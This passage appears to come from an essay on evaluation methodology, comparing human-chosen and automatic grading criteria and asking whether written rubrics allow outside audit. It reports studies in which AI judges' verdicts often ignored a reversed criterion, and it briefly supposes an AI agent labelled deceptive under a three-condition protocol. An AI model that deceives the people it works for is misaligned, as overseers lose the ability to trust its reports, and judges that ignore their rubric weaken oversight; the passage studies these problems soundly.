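Involving experts in choosing criteria can still help early on. Shankar and colleagues compared their tool with a fully automatic one on product descriptions. In their tool, a person chose the criteria and graded 16 outputs, and four checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions. The automatic tool used nine checks and caught 49%. Both wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions, so a failure had a likelihood ratio of 1.9 with human input and 1.3 without, which isn't strong evidence in either case.

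### What an audit can check

Apart from likelihood ratios, some people prefer written criteria because outsiders can read a rule, object to it and check whether a rater followed it, which they can't do with an overall impression. When Johnson and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write its own criteria for a braille notetaker, the criteria required a display for visual feedback, which is useless to a blind person. Because the mistake was written down, anyone who knew the device could point to it. A reviewer with the same misconception might have rejected good images for years without anyone finding out why.

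The same example shows the limit of the argument, because raters who applied that criterion perfectly would have passed any audit of their procedure and still produced wrong labels. Making a rule clearer doesn't necessarily help. When *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) used a language model to clarify rubrics without consulting human labels, its AI judges agreed more with one another but no more with people than before.

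An audit of a rubric's text can also miss how judges use it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of a criterion and left the conversation and the reply unchanged, so the verdict should have reversed too. It did in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama, two families of openly available models. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty, but that can hardly explain so many unchanged verdicts. The criterion's meaning often made no difference to the verdict, so reading the rubric would often not have shown why an answer failed.

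An auditor therefore needs test items as well as the rule, and test items work equally well on a reviewer who has no rule. That weakens the claim that only written criteria allow outside scrutiny. Written criteria do, however, add a way to dispute a single case. If a team labels a company's agent deceptive under the three-condition protocol, the company can argue that nothing in the transcript shows a motive. If the label rests on the ten-year reviewer's impression, the company can ask for her error rates, but it can't learn from them what she saw in this transcript. Where a label has consequences for somebody, being able to dispute it may be worth some loss of accuracy, provided that the team has measured the loss.
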